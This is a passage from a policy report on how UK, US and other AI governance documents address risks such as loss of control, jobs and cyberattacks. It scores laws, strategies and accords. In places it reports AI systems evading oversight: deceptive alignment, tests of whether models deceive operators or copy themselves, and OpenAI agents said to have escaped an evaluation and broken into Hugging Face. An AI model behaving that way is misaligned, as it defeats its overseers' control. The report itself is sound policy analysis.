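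Alignment and control scored high partly because of the instruments Franklin included. The safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which are voluntary company policies, both scored 2.3 in this area, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. Without these two frameworks, the average for alignment and control falls from 1.04 to about 0.91 and the average for economic and systemic risks rises slightly to 0.32, which still leaves a wide gap. Franklin also selected instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, and documents written for the makers of the most capable models are likely to cover control of those models more than unemployment.

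Some parts of loss of control get little attention despite the domain's high average. Franklin found almost nothing in any of the 21 instruments on monitoring for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while pursuing other goals. The better scores reflect practices AI companies already have, such as safety evaluations and testers' attempts to make a model misbehave.

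Franklin did all the scoring alone, so nobody knows how far a second reader would have agreed. Franklin published the excerpts and reasoning behind the scores so that others could challenge them. The sample is a bigger limitation for a study of governments, because the seven instruments that Franklin names include two European laws, an American risk management framework, the Bletchley Declaration and three company policies, but no national AI strategy.

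### Looking for artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with general abilities that match or exceed those of humans. In *AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge*, Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025) examined official documents from the European Union and 11 countries on five continents, and found that none addresses AGI. They suggest that lawmakers may consider existing laws adequate or think special laws will be necessary only once AGI exists.

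Lawmakers may also have used words other than "AGI". A search for that term would miss the EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk, which Uuk and colleagues take to include loss of control. Koundouri and colleagues acknowledge that AGI has no consistent definition and that this makes it hard to judge whether current policies deal with it.

They also calculated how often ten keywords occur, including "risk", "safe", "privacy", "liability" and "ethic". "Risk" makes up 0.885 per cent of the words in the Australian documents and 0.742 per cent in the British ones, but only 0.046 per cent in the Chinese ones. Yet Koundouri and colleagues describe Chinese policy as strict, with compulsory registration and content controls aimed partly at threats to national security. The word count alone is therefore not evidence that China takes fewer precautions than Australia.

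"Risk" is as frequent in the EU AI Act as in the Australian documents, but "high-risk" is the name of a legal category in the Act, so the word recurs whenever the Act sets out duties for that category. None of the ten keywords concerns jobs, energy, water or human control, so the counts cannot be used to rank the types of risk this report covers.

The documents also serve different purposes. For the United Kingdom, Koundouri and colleagues describe the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 and a bill that had received only its first reading in the House of Lords, neither of which is a binding regulation like the EU AI Act. If one document doesn't mention AGI, that is weak evidence about whether the country's other documents do.

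### What the strategies emphasise

Studies confined to national strategies avoid that mixture, but their categories leave out much of the subject. In *How countries write their AI futures*, an article for LSE Business Review, Antoine and Chalmers compared the latest strategies of 56 countries, scoring each on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Because their method works on the text as a whole, two countries can score alike even when they use different vocabulary. Safety and catastrophic risk are not among the themes, so a chapter on loss of control would affect a country's scores only indirectly, perhaps by raising those for regulation or ethics.

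Antoine and Chalmers then grouped countries with similar scores. The United States is in a group with Bangladesh, Brazil and Ethiopia, among others, and China is in one with India, Japan and Estonia. They conclude that the usual division into American, European and Chinese models is a poor guide to what strategies emphasise. This is a reason not to infer a country's position on risk from its alliances. The theme scores measure only emphasis, so they don't show whether a government presents climate, for example, as a danger of AI or as a problem that AI will help to solve.

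Even when researchers judge a country's policy by a single strategy document, their choice of document can also change the result. For the United States, Antoine and Chalmers used the AI Action Plan of 2025. They note that the government's shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have led them to place the country differently.

Radu also sorted the contents of 25 strategies, from countries in different regions and income groups, under eight headings. These include ethics, regulation, the workforce and environmental sustainability but, as with Antoine and Chalmers, nothing specifically on loss of control. A few strategies have sections on "green AI", but the large majority of governments plan to deploy AI without accounting for its ecological impact. Radu concludes that support for innovation still dominates. Other researchers have compared 22 European strategies, and a separate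 study covers African strategies.

Close reading can show things that scores cannot, such as how a government justifies its plans. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, analysed 14 documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, including a speech by President Macron and a summary of the Pentagon's AI strategy. They first looked for common themes across all the texts, regardless of country, and then worked out how the themes fit together into a story.

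Bareis and Katzenbach found much the same story in all four countries. In this story, AI is inevitable and will transform society, other nations are competing for it, and the country needs it to prosper. The outcome is uncertain, with both hopes and fears, so national leaders must guide AI's development. The countries differ in the society they then imagine, but each government spends large sums on its own vision. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that this spending helps bring about the imagined future and makes it harder to change course.

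If this reading is right, the framing limits how a strategy can respond to risk. A government that describes AI as inevitable can promise to guide it or make it safer, but proposing to delay it or do without it would contradict the strategy's opening pages. Fears can even become a reason to move faster, because the framing presents national leadership as the answer to uncertainty. However, the texts predate the 2023 extinction statement, and 14 documents from four powerful countries can't show how other governments write.

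Bareis and Katzenbach also give the always imminent arrival of "general AI" as an example of a myth, by which they mean a story that has influence whether or not it is true. Koundouri and colleagues, by contrast, treat the absence of AGI from official documents as a gap. If a strategy doesn't mention AGI, one careful researcher could record a failure while another might be relieved. Counting mentions of AGI cannot resolve that disagreement, because it concerns how likely AGI is and what governments should do about it.

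### Is existential risk the most neglected?

In these comparisons, some other kinds of risk are more neglected than existential risk. Franklin's average for long-term and existential risks is 0.67, about twice the averages for human and societal risks (0.35) and for economic and systemic risks (0.30). In the American federal documents, AI pursuing its own goals appears as often as environmental harm and nearly twice as often as power centralisation. Dangerous capabilities, a category that also includes help for terrorists and criminals, appear in more than three times as many documents as environmental harm.

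The federal documents cover some societal risks much more than others. Of the 684 documents, 130 mention disinformation, surveillance and influence, and 87 mention unfair discrimination. Far fewer mention risks concerning who gains and who loses from AI, such as inequality and poorer employment (36), power centralisation (21) and the devaluation of human effort (16). Treating societal risk as a single category would hide this difference.

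There is also reason to doubt that the same order holds in national strategies. Neither of the two studies that rank loss of control against other risks used a sample of strategies. Antoine and Chalmers and Radu did study strategies, and both had separate categories for the workforce and the environment but not for loss of control. They may just have been more interested in the workforce and the environment, but if they chose categories to match what strategies usually contain, loss of control is probably rarer there than jobs or climate. Existential risk could therefore be the most neglected risk in strategies even if it is not in wider AI policy.

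Neglect can also mean too little attention for the size of the danger. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought power centralisation was about as likely to cause a catastrophe as AI pursuing its own goals. But only one federal document has good coverage of power centralisation, compared with ten for AI pursuing its own goals, so by those estimates power centralisation is more neglected. The estimates covered other catastrophes as well as extinction, however, and someone who thinks extinction is far worse than any other disaster could accept them and still consider existential risk the most neglected.

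### What a better study would need

To answer the question for national strategies, researchers would have to start from all the countries that have one, with a fixed cutoff date, read the texts in their original languages, and score each strategy separately from laws, institutes and other instruments. For a wider score that includes those instruments, they would also have to look for general laws on water, energy, employment and competition. Otherwise, they would find environmental and economic risks neglected partly because they had left out those laws.

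At least two people should score each document independently. The percentage of scores on which they agree would be misleading because most scores are zero. If two scorers assigned levels at random in Franklin's proportions, they would still agree in about 44 per cent of cases (0.58² + 0.30² + 0.10² + 0.02²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Scorers who agreed in 80 per cent of cases would have a kappa of (0.80 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.64.

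A language model could still do much of the work, provided the researchers tested it on documents chosen because they contain the rare risks. The researchers would also have to test it separately in each language and check that it can tell a real provision from a paragraph that only sounds official.

The scores should also record what the government says about each risk, since two strategies can devote equal space to energy even if one government plans to limit data centres' consumption and the other plans to build more power stations for them. Studies of documents measure only promises, so researchers would also need to check a year or two later, for a sample of countries, whether the ministry had hired the testers or paid for the programme that its strategy announced.

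## The United Kingdom, 2021 to 2026

The United Kingdom is a good case for comparing promises with later action. In September 2021, twenty months before the extinction statement, its government wrote about AI that does not share human aims. Since then, ministers have set up an institute to study the danger, renamed it and given it more money, but they have not passed a law requiring anyone to test a frontier model or act on the results.

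### The 2021 strategy

The UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan to make Britain a "global AI superpower". Most of it concerns skills, computing power, data, finance and trade. Near the end, in the part on governance, the government says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would bring. "Non-aligned" AI has aims that differ from human ones.

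In an earlier passage, officials raised the subject almost apologetically. They recalled that since the 1950s the promised breakthroughs had always been "about 20 years away", and they accepted that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept". But they argued that concern about it was not confined to the fringes of the field. The government's "first focus" would be the economic and social effects of existing systems, while it watched how the technology developed.

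Three actions followed. The Office for AI, the team then in charge of AI policy across government, was to coordinate an assessment of long-term risks, including whether the government had enough technical expertise. Within about six months, ministers would establish "horizon scanning functions" to make the government more aware of AI safety. They would also work with defence and security officials and leading researchers to understand how to prevent catastrophic risks. This third action was scheduled for the "next 12 months and beyond", so it had no fixed deadline.

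On its own, the sentence about AGI would reach only level 1 of the four coverage levels. The actions just bring the strategy to level 2, because an outsider could have asked the Office for AI the following spring whether the horizon scanning had begun. All three actions were meant to produce knowledge, and none would have restricted a developer. The passage on long-term risk also contains no budget, although other parts of the strategy itemise much of the £2.3 billion that the government had invested in AI since 2014. *Innovation and opportunity* (Kazim, Almeida and colleagues, 2021) describes the whole strategy as primarily a "signalling" document, a description that suits the passage on AGI well.

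The strategy's discussion of workers mainly concerns a shortage. Employers had advertised more than 110,000 AI and data science jobs in 2020 and struggled to fill many of them, so the government offered training courses and new visas. Officials showed little concern about dependence on foreign firms, and counted DeepMind among Britain's strengths though Google had owned it since 2014. They promised to review semiconductor supply chains and to use investment-screening powers against "a small number of potentially concerning actors", but they seem to have been more worried about hostile buyers than about reliance on friendly suppliers.

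### An institute that can test but not forbid

The AI Safety Institute came out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Sunak recalls them warning that AI was improving ever faster, that even they had not expected such rapid progress, and that it would greatly affect jobs, security and the work of the state. He announced the institute that November at the Bletchley summit.

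The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute's purpose as to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI. Two years earlier, the resemblance of AI risks to science fiction had been treated as something to excuse. In the 2023 foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, quoted the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

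The institute's early tests would cover misuse, effects on society, the strength of companies' safeguards, and loss of control. To assess loss of control, staff would examine whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people tried to intervene. They might also track how well AI systems could build more powerful ones, a process called recursive self-improvement that alarmed ministers three years later. The government noted that some experts feared a loss of control with "potentially catastrophic and permanent consequences", which is close to existential risk because the harm would be permanent.

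According to the same paper, the institute "is not a regulator", would never certify a model as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one. Companies would share information with it voluntarily. Even if its staff found that a model could evade shutdown, the developer could still release it. The paper is still a clear level 2, because it names tests and an organisation to run them.

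Donelan wrote that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology and concentrate "unaccountable power into the hands of a few". The planned tests of AI's effects on society covered bias, manipulation, privacy and trust in institutions, but not job loss, so job loss stayed at level 1.

### From safety to security

In January 2025 the new Labour government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed at growth. Its main proposal on the dangers of advanced AI was to continue supporting and expanding the institute. It added no new measure against catastrophic risk, so it scores 1, lower than the 2021 strategy. *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025) groups the plan with American and EU plans of the same year, as part of a general shift from shared safety frameworks towards innovation and competition.

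The government renamed the institute a month later. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle (2025), wrote that the AI Security Institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, which his department would handle through other programmes. He also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

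Kyle addressed loss of control at the end of the letter. Citing the International AI Safety Report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that the government must not ignore them. He attached no task to this warning, so the letter stays at level 1 for loss of control, although it reaches level 2 for misuse.

Critics saw the new name as a turn towards the military. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* cites the institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and argues that using frontier AI in defence creates security risks. But the change has some merit, because some tests need secret knowledge about weapons, and security agencies have staff and influence that a research body lacks. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the institute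 works with the National Cyber Security Centre and appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart, though neither has direct regulatory powers. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the communications intelligence agency, became the UK institute's interim director in September 2025.

The security framing also made it easier to combine warnings about AI with a policy of growth. The introduction to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes AI as central to the government's growth plans, and says security risks should be addressed so that the public will trust AI and organisations can adopt it safely. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, praised the report for putting "evidence, not speculation" at the centre of the debate, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. By April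 2026 the most urgent danger was hacking. WiredGov's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) reports that the government wrote to companies after some new models proved able to find weaknesses in cyber defences at unprecedented speed.

### "Doomerism" and the missing bill

When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, AI was a "largely peripheral" issue for him, according to the Financial Times (quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In a September letter published by UK Parliament, a parliamentary committee asked ministers whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that incident or whether the government was considering statutory requirements.

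On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. A week earlier, a government update on AI had listed no frontier AI bill. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, wanted a new treaty on the safe development of superintelligence. The Cabinet Office's reply addressed testing capacity rather than the rules Jones had asked for, saying that Britain had the "best-funded, best-resourced" security institute in the world, as AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports.

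At the Labour Party conference, Narayan said he was most focused on cyberattacks, and was also concerned about biochemical risk and about models that go beyond their instructions (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). He took warnings from AI companies' staff seriously and thought testing "clearly insufficient", but he found the logical steps from such incidents to an existential threat "quite significant and severe". A few days later, on 1 October, he complained of too much "doomerism" in Westminster and said he wanted a middle way between that and "boomerism" (PoliticsHome, 2026, *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister*).

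He also opposed legislating for the moment. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports his claim that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. He argued that the country lacked the power supply and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no reason to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

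John Buyers, an AI lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that the minister was overstating the law. A developer who trains a model in Britain on other people's work without a licence risks a civil suit from the owners, but training itself is not prohibited. A developer with licences, or with enough material of its own, may go ahead. Copyright law also does little about training abroad. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

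Even if Narayan had been right about the law, he would have overlooked the main danger. A model trained in California can attack a British ministry or escape its developer's control even if nobody builds anything in Britain. To reduce that risk, a British bill would have to regulate the models that companies sell or operate in the country, wherever they were trained.

A better argument against a bill is that the institute could lose some of its access to models. Companies now let its staff examine models before release, and they may be less forthcoming with a body whose findings could stop a launch. Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports that Ben Spencer, the Conservative spokesman on AI, wants ministers to protect this advance access and to cut burdens on British firms. Supporters of a bill can reply that voluntary access is least secure when it matters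 most, because a company with an alarming model has the strongest reason to refuse access.

### The Budget

John Healey, the chancellor, promised a "distinctively British" approach to AI in the autumn Budget. Nation.Cymru lists these measures:

| Purpose | Money |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, to develop standards against AI's risks | £120 million |
| Biosecurity lab to prepare for pandemics | £100 million, plus up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic |
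| Centre for detecting cyber threats with AI | £70 million |
| Sovereign AI fund for British AI firms | £60 million |
| Contracts to use AI in areas such as the NHS | £60 million |
| Research on how AI will change industry | £10 million a year |

The £120 million is large relative to the institute's budget. The American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, which implies that the institute spends about $80 million (£60 million) a year. The new money would raise the annual budget by about two-thirds if it has to last three years, or triple the budget for one year if it all arrives in that year. The government also puts the Budget's total at £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. This total probably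 overlaps with the amounts in the table, so adding them would count some of the money twice.

The Budget clearly reaches level 2 on loss of control because it gives a named body money for a stated task. It also raises job loss to level 2, but only just. The £10 million a year will help officials understand how AI changes industry and how the country should prepare, but it will not financially support workers who lose their jobs. The Treasury also expects a separate £20.4 billion for state-owned lenders to create more than 100,000 jobs in AI and other sectors.

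The government's response to dependence on foreign firms is harder to judge. Narayan said that people on the left who don't want to build AI would hand it to foreign countries, while some on the right would let "tech barons" do as they liked. The sovereign AI fund directly addresses the first danger. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, may pay for two-thirds of the biosecurity lab, and government experts worked with OpenAI to contain a flaw in the PHP programming language that took 32 government services offline. Such cooperation may be the quickest way to protect the country, but it also makes ministers more reliant on companies whose models the institute is supposed to judge independently.

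### The letter and the four guardrails

On 29 November the institute's directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks, and he had the letter published the next day on the institute's website (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors warned that companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, so recursive self-improvement without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". They remained "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that they knew of no reliable evidence that these techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*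 quotes these passages.

The warning carries some weight because the directors run a body that has tested frontier models for years, and because they admit their uncertainty. They did not predict a date, and "could" leaves the probability open. The lack of reliable evidence that safety techniques will keep working weakens any policy that assumes they will, though it is not evidence that they will fail.

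Burnham presented the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, on 30 November. The world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", he said, and humans must always retain control over AI systems. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives his four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
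- Developers are open about the risks they know of and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI is a force for good, built for science and medicine and kept out of the hands of bad actors.

The first guardrail is the most ambitious and the hardest to verify. If the directors are right about current techniques, no developer can yet prove that it meets this condition for much more capable systems. The second and third are easier to turn into rules, because a regulator could require a report within a set number of hours or give inspectors access to a model. None of the four would limit the pace of development. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, went further in November by including managing the pace of frontier AI among his principles for legislation, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks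 Near 'Tipping Point'*.

Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered the institute's expertise to other countries. He asked companies to be transparent and to cooperate with the institute, but announced no penalty for refusing. His proposals score 2 on loss of control. On the day he spoke, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to make it safer. The company made that decision itself, and British law would not have required the delay.

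Ministers were much readier to legislate on cyberattacks. An attack the week before had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline, and Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools, though investigators had not yet established who they were. His government plans to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours and would impose tougher fines for non-compliance. It would also cover data centres and managed IT providers. Once in force, the bill would be level 3 for cyberattacks on essential services. It would place duties on a hospital or water company that a runaway model might attack, but not on the model's developer. The rules might not cover government departments either, since ministers have promised only to review whether they should.

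Lynch (2026), in *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*, reports that Narayan suggested on 2 December that he was worried about human extinction. Two months earlier he had complained about doomerism, but the change may be smaller than it seems, because he had already said in September that he took such warnings seriously. His practical advice that morning was for people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks, so he seems to have kept the ranking he gave at the party conference.

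Burnham's emphasis changed too. At the United Nations in September, he said the first industrial revolution, which began in the north of England, had brought workers enormous suffering before things improved. He wanted elected governments serving working people to make the fundamental decisions about AI, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026). In November he still hoped AI would create good jobs, but he did not mention work in any of his four guardrails.

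### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit is due to take place in Manchester on 27 and 28 November that year. His model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when, he told the UN, small working groups agreed on principles that each country then implemented. He accepts that the world cannot wait for the summit to act. If recursive self-improvement has come much closer within months, a year is a long time to spend negotiating principles that countries would still have to implement.

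All G20 members, including Britain, have already endorsed a different approach, the American "Carolina Principles", at a meeting in North Carolina. These non-binding guidelines favour separate rules for each sector, advise against new AI regulators and recommend that governments consider the cost of delaying new products (Eastland, *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*). Before the endorsement, in early September, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*).

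The two texts are partly compatible. If existing bodies, such as the AI Security Institute, carried out independent checks on developers, no new regulator would be needed for them. But the single regulator the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants would go against guidelines Britain has just supported. Burnham would also need the agreement of an American president who has dismissed international guardrails, and without the United States a compact would not cover most of the companies it is meant for.

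G20 leaders are due to consider the Carolina Principles near Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus* confirms the dates. Burnham has promised that the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the meeting. Those details should show whether "humans must always retain control" is a requirement that models can be tested against, and who would have to act if a model failed.

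## The United States, 2016 to 2026

A British law on frontier AI would apply mostly to American companies, which the US government can regulate more directly than the British government can. Over ten years, US federal officials first treated superintelligence as a research topic, then required companies to report on models that might evade human control, and later adopted a voluntary scheme that tests how well models can hack. Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, but California and New York have.

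### A research topic in 2016

The Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* in October 2016. In it, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, considered the fear that a superintelligent machine might escape human control. The council concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". It thought the best preparation was to address the safety, security and privacy problems of existing systems while funding research on longer-term risks. Members of the public who commented mostly agreed that broad regulation of AI research would be "inadvisable at this time".

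A federal research plan from the same month contains more detail. One of its seven priorities was the safety and security of AI systems, and there officials discussed recursive self-improvement. They wanted research on how to check that a self-modifying system keeps its designers' goals, and on "confinement strategies" to stop a system from escaping during an evaluation. The second problem did occur ten years later, when OpenAI's agents escaped during an evaluation. But the plan did not assign this work to any agency or fund it, so it remains at level 1.

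The White House gave job loss much higher priority. In December 2016 it published a separate report on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, which also covered income support and the distribution of AI's gains. Obama left office a month later, so his officials had little time to act on it.

### Biden's order and its revocation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. CSET's AGORA archive, which lists it as *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, classes it as applying mainly to the government and includes discrimination, privacy and labour disruption among its subjects. However, the order's strongest provision bound companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president demand information from industry, to make developers of the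 most powerful models report their training plans and safety test results. The interim reporting threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

The order defined these models partly by their potential to help a non-expert make a biological weapon, to carry out powerful cyberattacks, or to evade "human control or oversight" by deceiving people. A president had therefore included a form of loss of control in a legal definition. The order reached level 3 for reporting, but it did not stop a developer from releasing a model that had failed a test.

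President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the Commerce Department had finished a permanent reporting rule. Three days later he ordered his staff to write a new plan.

### The AI Action Plan

The resulting plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", was published in July 2025 and is the document to use for the narrow reading of American policy. The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) calls it the president's AI strategy. Its 30 sections fall under three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Trump signed three executive orders alongside it. According to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025), the orders sped up the building of data centres, promoted exports of American AI, and directed agencies to buy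 only language models that are accurate and ideologically neutral.

On the risks this report covers, the plan recommends these measures:

- **Biological misuse.** Institutions with federal research money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The government would enforce this requirement and wouldn't rely on the institutions' own assurances.
- **Cyber misuse.** The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre to share information about AI-related threats with operators of critical infrastructure, and agencies would prepare for incidents involving AI.
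- **Model evaluation.** A federal testing centre would work with developers to check frontier models for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It would also examine foreign models for security flaws and hostile influence.
- **Interpretability and control.** The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead a programme on understanding how models reach their outputs, on controlling AI systems, and on making them resist attack.
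- **Workers.** The Labor Department would create a research hub to study AI's effect on jobs, and would direct existing funds towards rapid retraining for people who lose theirs.

Most of these are level 2 provisions because they name an agency and a task. The DNA rule would reach level 3 once agencies adopted it, though it would exempt private laboratories without federal money. The retraining provision goes further than Britain's research on how AI will change industry, but it offers displaced workers courses without an income.

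None of the 30 section headings mentions loss of control or extinction. The closest is the section on interpretability and control, where officials admit that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and say this makes AI difficult to use for defence and other work where lives are at stake. This section's research could still help to prevent loss of control, so it deserves credit at level 2. But officials who see unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to military use may consider the problem solved when the armed forces can rely on a model, which is a lower standard than keeping control of a system that tries to deceive its operators.

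The aim of winning also determines which measures the plan puts first. The plan starts from the claim that the United States is in a race for "global dominance". Its first section is about removing regulation, and its last two are about testing for national security risks and about biosecurity. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) describes the plan's approach to security as vigilance against foreign adversaries, mainly through export controls, protection of intellectual property and security screening. These tools keep American models away from rivals but do little about harm that an American model causes at home. The plan also encourages developers to release model weights, partly to spread American technology abroad, though such releases are irreversible. The plan may be so firm about screening DNA orders because this doesn't slow AI companies down, whereas a measure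 that delayed a new model would conflict with the aim of winning.

### The federal testing centre

In June 2025 the Commerce Department changed the name of the US AI Safety Institute, founded under Biden, to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had renamed its own institute four months earlier. CAISI belongs to the standards agency NIST and is the main federal contact for AI developers. By June 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to let it review their models.

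The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, points out two limits of the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements gave testers access to new models before and after release but did not require anyone to publish the results, and some frontier companies had not signed any agreement.

CAISI has about $10 million a year. The Action Plan gave it work on weapons, cyberattacks, foreign models and control research, so it can spend at most about $2.5 million on each, on average. When Trump set up a new testing scheme in 2026, he gave the leading role to an intelligence agency rather than CAISI.

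### The June order

The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contains the text of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, leads the technical work. Agencies first develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is for banks, hospitals and utilities to repair their systems before attackers get the same model.

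The period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some people in the industry wanted 14. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order as an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

A developer does not have to submit a model, wait for the result or correct what the testers find. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance. Its threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens, or at hiding its intentions from its operators, would not be covered. The order clearly reaches level 2 on cyberattacks but adds nothing on loss of control.

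The Congressional Research Service also notes that a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the dangers. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury, which is supposed to run a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, had not specifically requested funds for it. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge the scheme. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House would not say whether it would publish it.

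The order's mandatory provisions are aimed at government agencies and criminals. Homeland Security must issue binding instructions on defending civilian federal networks, and prosecutors must give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Neither provision clearly covers an AI system that breaks into computers without being told to, because the main computer crime law depends on a person's knowledge or intent.

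Federal officials have other ways to apply pressure. Also in June, the Commerce Department required export licences for certain Anthropic models while allowing their release to specified partners. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. These episodes show that federal officials can stop a release. But such interventions are a poor substitute for a rule, because companies can't predict what will trigger one and the public can't tell whether officials would treat another company the same way.

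Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum directing the military and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster. It requires their AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The government has no equally direct control requirement for models sold to the public.

### The accord with six companies

After the summer's incidents, Trump invited technology executives to the White House. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

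1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in relation to cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone corrects any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
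4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

The first commitment plainly describes a kind of loss of control, and it applies during training, which is when OpenAI's agents caused some of their trouble. The June order covers neither loss of control nor training. Yet the companies choose their own auditors and methods. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method, though the companies will meet to agree on standards. An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and without a shared method, reports on different companies' models would be hard to compare.

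Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is level 2 and carries no penalty for a company that ignores it, but the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a definition within 60 days. In November he said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, would also require the term. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026) presents the change as an attempt to improve the technology's image with voters. The change also makes American documents harder to compare with others, because superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, but a federal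 document may now use the word for an ordinary chatbot.

### The Super Intelligence Force

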